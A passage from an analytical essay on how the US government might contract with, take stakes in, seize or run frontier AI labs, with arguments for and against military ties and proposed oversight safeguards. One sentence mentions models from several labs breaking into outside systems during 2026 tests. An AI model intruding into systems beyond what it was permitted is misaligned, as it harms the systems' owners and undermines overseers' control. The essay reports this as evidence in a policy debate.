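| Contracts | Use of the models | Weakens limits on military use; has little effect on limits on training |
| Soft nationalization | Knowledge of new models and influence over their release | Makes limits enforceable, but officials may exempt their own uses |
| Minority stake | A share of the profits | Gives the government a financial reason to oppose limits |
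| Majority stake or seizure | Control of the company | Lets the government stop work, or speed it up |
| Government-run project | Direct control of research | Makes a treaty easier to carry out, but hides the work from critics |

Parts of the first two stages are already in place. In 2023, Biden's order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers to report on their models. Trump's early-access program is voluntary, but several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects them to take part and to consult it before major releases.

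The Cairo Review suggests four events that could lead to tighter control: a model that is clearly dangerous, a major advance that officials learn about too late, heavy military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough. The first and third had partly happened by mid-2026. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with help from Anthropic engineers working there. The agency also decides which models the early-access program covers, so it can help keep a dangerous model from the public while wanting that model for itself. Soft nationalization could produce strict limits on public releases and almost none on the government's own use.

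State ownership creates a different conflict of interest: the government would be regulating a company it partly owned, as Abdullahi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. A small stake would also give it little control. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of shares will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely, so ordinary shares would bring the government money but little say in decisions.

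The government could also seize a company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains that the Constitution requires "just compensation" for seized property but does not otherwise limit what the government can take. In his example, the government gains control of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each by paying the shareholders $200 million. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it sold shares to the public, more than the defense appropriation proposed for 2027. Porcaro thinks the government might pay much less, though shareholders could dispute the price in court.

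A president would also need legal authority to nationalize a lab. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authorization from Congress. A recent draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions possible nationalization in connection with superintelligence, but the Cairo Review treats this as contingency planning.

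A government-run project modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would remove the profit motive. It would also put one owner in charge of stopping the work, an arrangement that helped the United States and the Soviet Union carry out their arms treaties. But Livermore oversold the X-ray laser even though it was a government laboratory. A secret project would also lose the competing experts and outside researchers who now criticize the labs, and China would probably treat it as a weapons program.

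### The case for closer ties

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that software engineers owe something to the country that made their companies possible. They think Silicon Valley spent too much of its talent on consumer products while America's rivals worked on military AI. They also argue that if democracies refuse to build the best weapons, less scrupulous governments will have them. In his 2024 essay *The Defense Reformation*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, blames monopsony, a market with a single buyer, for slow and expensive weapons programs. He wants more competition among buyers inside the Pentagon, and notes that Chrysler once made both cars and missiles.

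The two men's company profits from closer ties, but their argument has merit. Companies with large civilian businesses can develop technology with their own money and don't need a war to survive. Eisenhower was uneasy about a permanent arms industry because it had replaced manufacturers that had civilian businesses.

Supporters also argue that state involvement makes powerful technology more accountable. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off funding, and courts can hear complaints, while a lab's executives answer mainly to investors or, at Anthropic, to its founders. This argument works only if Congress and the courts can find out what the government is doing with the models. The terms of the 2025 agreements became public because a news site sued for them. The need for good military technology is a reason to buy from labs, but it doesn't justify exempting them from limits on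 what they build.

### The critics' case

Frazier, a law scholar, wrote his article in response to an October 2024 national security memorandum. In it, Biden told agencies to use AI throughout national security work, buy labs' models faster and help the labs obtain talent and resources. Frazier argues that only a few companies could benefit and that each purchase would strengthen their position. He also objects that the memorandum had no plan for a technical failure or a financial collapse in the industry. He cites Boeing as a warning. It receives only 3.3 percent of defense contracts, but its troubles affect the government because it is one of three companies competing to launch national security satellites.

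Frazier proposes three principles: the government should encourage competition among labs, seek de-escalation with China, and use only thoroughly vetted models, even if they are slightly less advanced. The events of 2026 support his concern about dependence, since the Pentagon had relied on one lab, but they give less support to his case for competition. He expects competition to let the government choose models that better protect safety and civil liberties. But competition helps buyers get what they want, so it promotes restraint only if the government wants restraint. The Pentagon used its choice of suppliers to replace the lab that insisted on limits.

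In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) make the more technical argument that military use of AI is lowering the standard of safety. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought experts should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target of 0.1.

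No public body has set such a threshold for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that labs have filled the gap with their own standards, citing the race with China to justify more risk. They call this safety revisionism because labs keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but change its meaning. In engineering, a "safety case" is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Labs use the term for broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a catastrophe, without saying what probability of catastrophe they would accept.

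A military buyer may mistake a lab's general tests for proof that a model is safe enough for a particular job. Existing engineering standards show how much reliability could be lost. At the strictest of four common safety levels, a system fails between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of the times it is needed, and at the loosest, between 1 and 10 percent. If commanders relied on a system 10,000 times a year, the strictest level would allow at most one failure and the loosest up to 1,000. Khlaaf and West add that commercial models bring new security weaknesses, so adopting them hastily could leave the American military worse off against China.

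Their argument is convincing for specific military uses, where engineers can define and count failures. It is weaker where they dismiss the dangers of powerful models as speculative, because models from several labs broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. A general-purpose model also has no single use to certify, so its broader abilities must be tested too. And labs are not always the ones lowering the standard, since in the Anthropic dispute the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions.

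### Testing the proposed safeguards

Requiring the government to publish its agreements with labs would address secrecy. It would have let Congress compare the limits OpenAI announced with the contract itself. Some operational details have to stay secret, but publishing a general rule on surveillance or autonomous weapons would not reveal a target. Publication would show only what the parties had promised, so inspectors with access to usage records would have to check whether the military kept to the terms.

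Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires the government to use several suppliers. This protects the government if one lab fails or refuses to continue, but it also makes each lab easier to replace when it objects. To prevent labs from winning business by dropping the most important limits, Congress would have to make those limits law for every supplier.

Independent technical staff would make Congress less reliant on labs for advice. Congress once had such a staff in its Office of Technology Assessment, which warned in 1988 that the software for Reagan's missile defense might fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. Congress closed the office in 1995 to save money. A new office would struggle to match the labs' salaries, but it would only need to judge claims about models, not build them. It would need a legal right to test unreleased models and see classified results, since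 the Pentagon withheld data even from GAO. It could also help Congress set the risk thresholds that Khlaaf and West find missing, and officials would then have to show that a model met them before using it in a weapon.

Limits on exclusive access are meant to keep one agency or a few companies from holding a far more capable model than everyone else. But they conflict with the sensible safety practice of giving a model first to organizations that can repair the weaknesses it finds, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A time limit on restricted access would reduce the conflict if an independent body could extend it for a dangerous model. Congress's own experts and outside evaluators should also be able to test any model the intelligence agencies use, even if the public can't. Staff who report misuse would need legal protection too, especially as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people are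 left to notice misuse.
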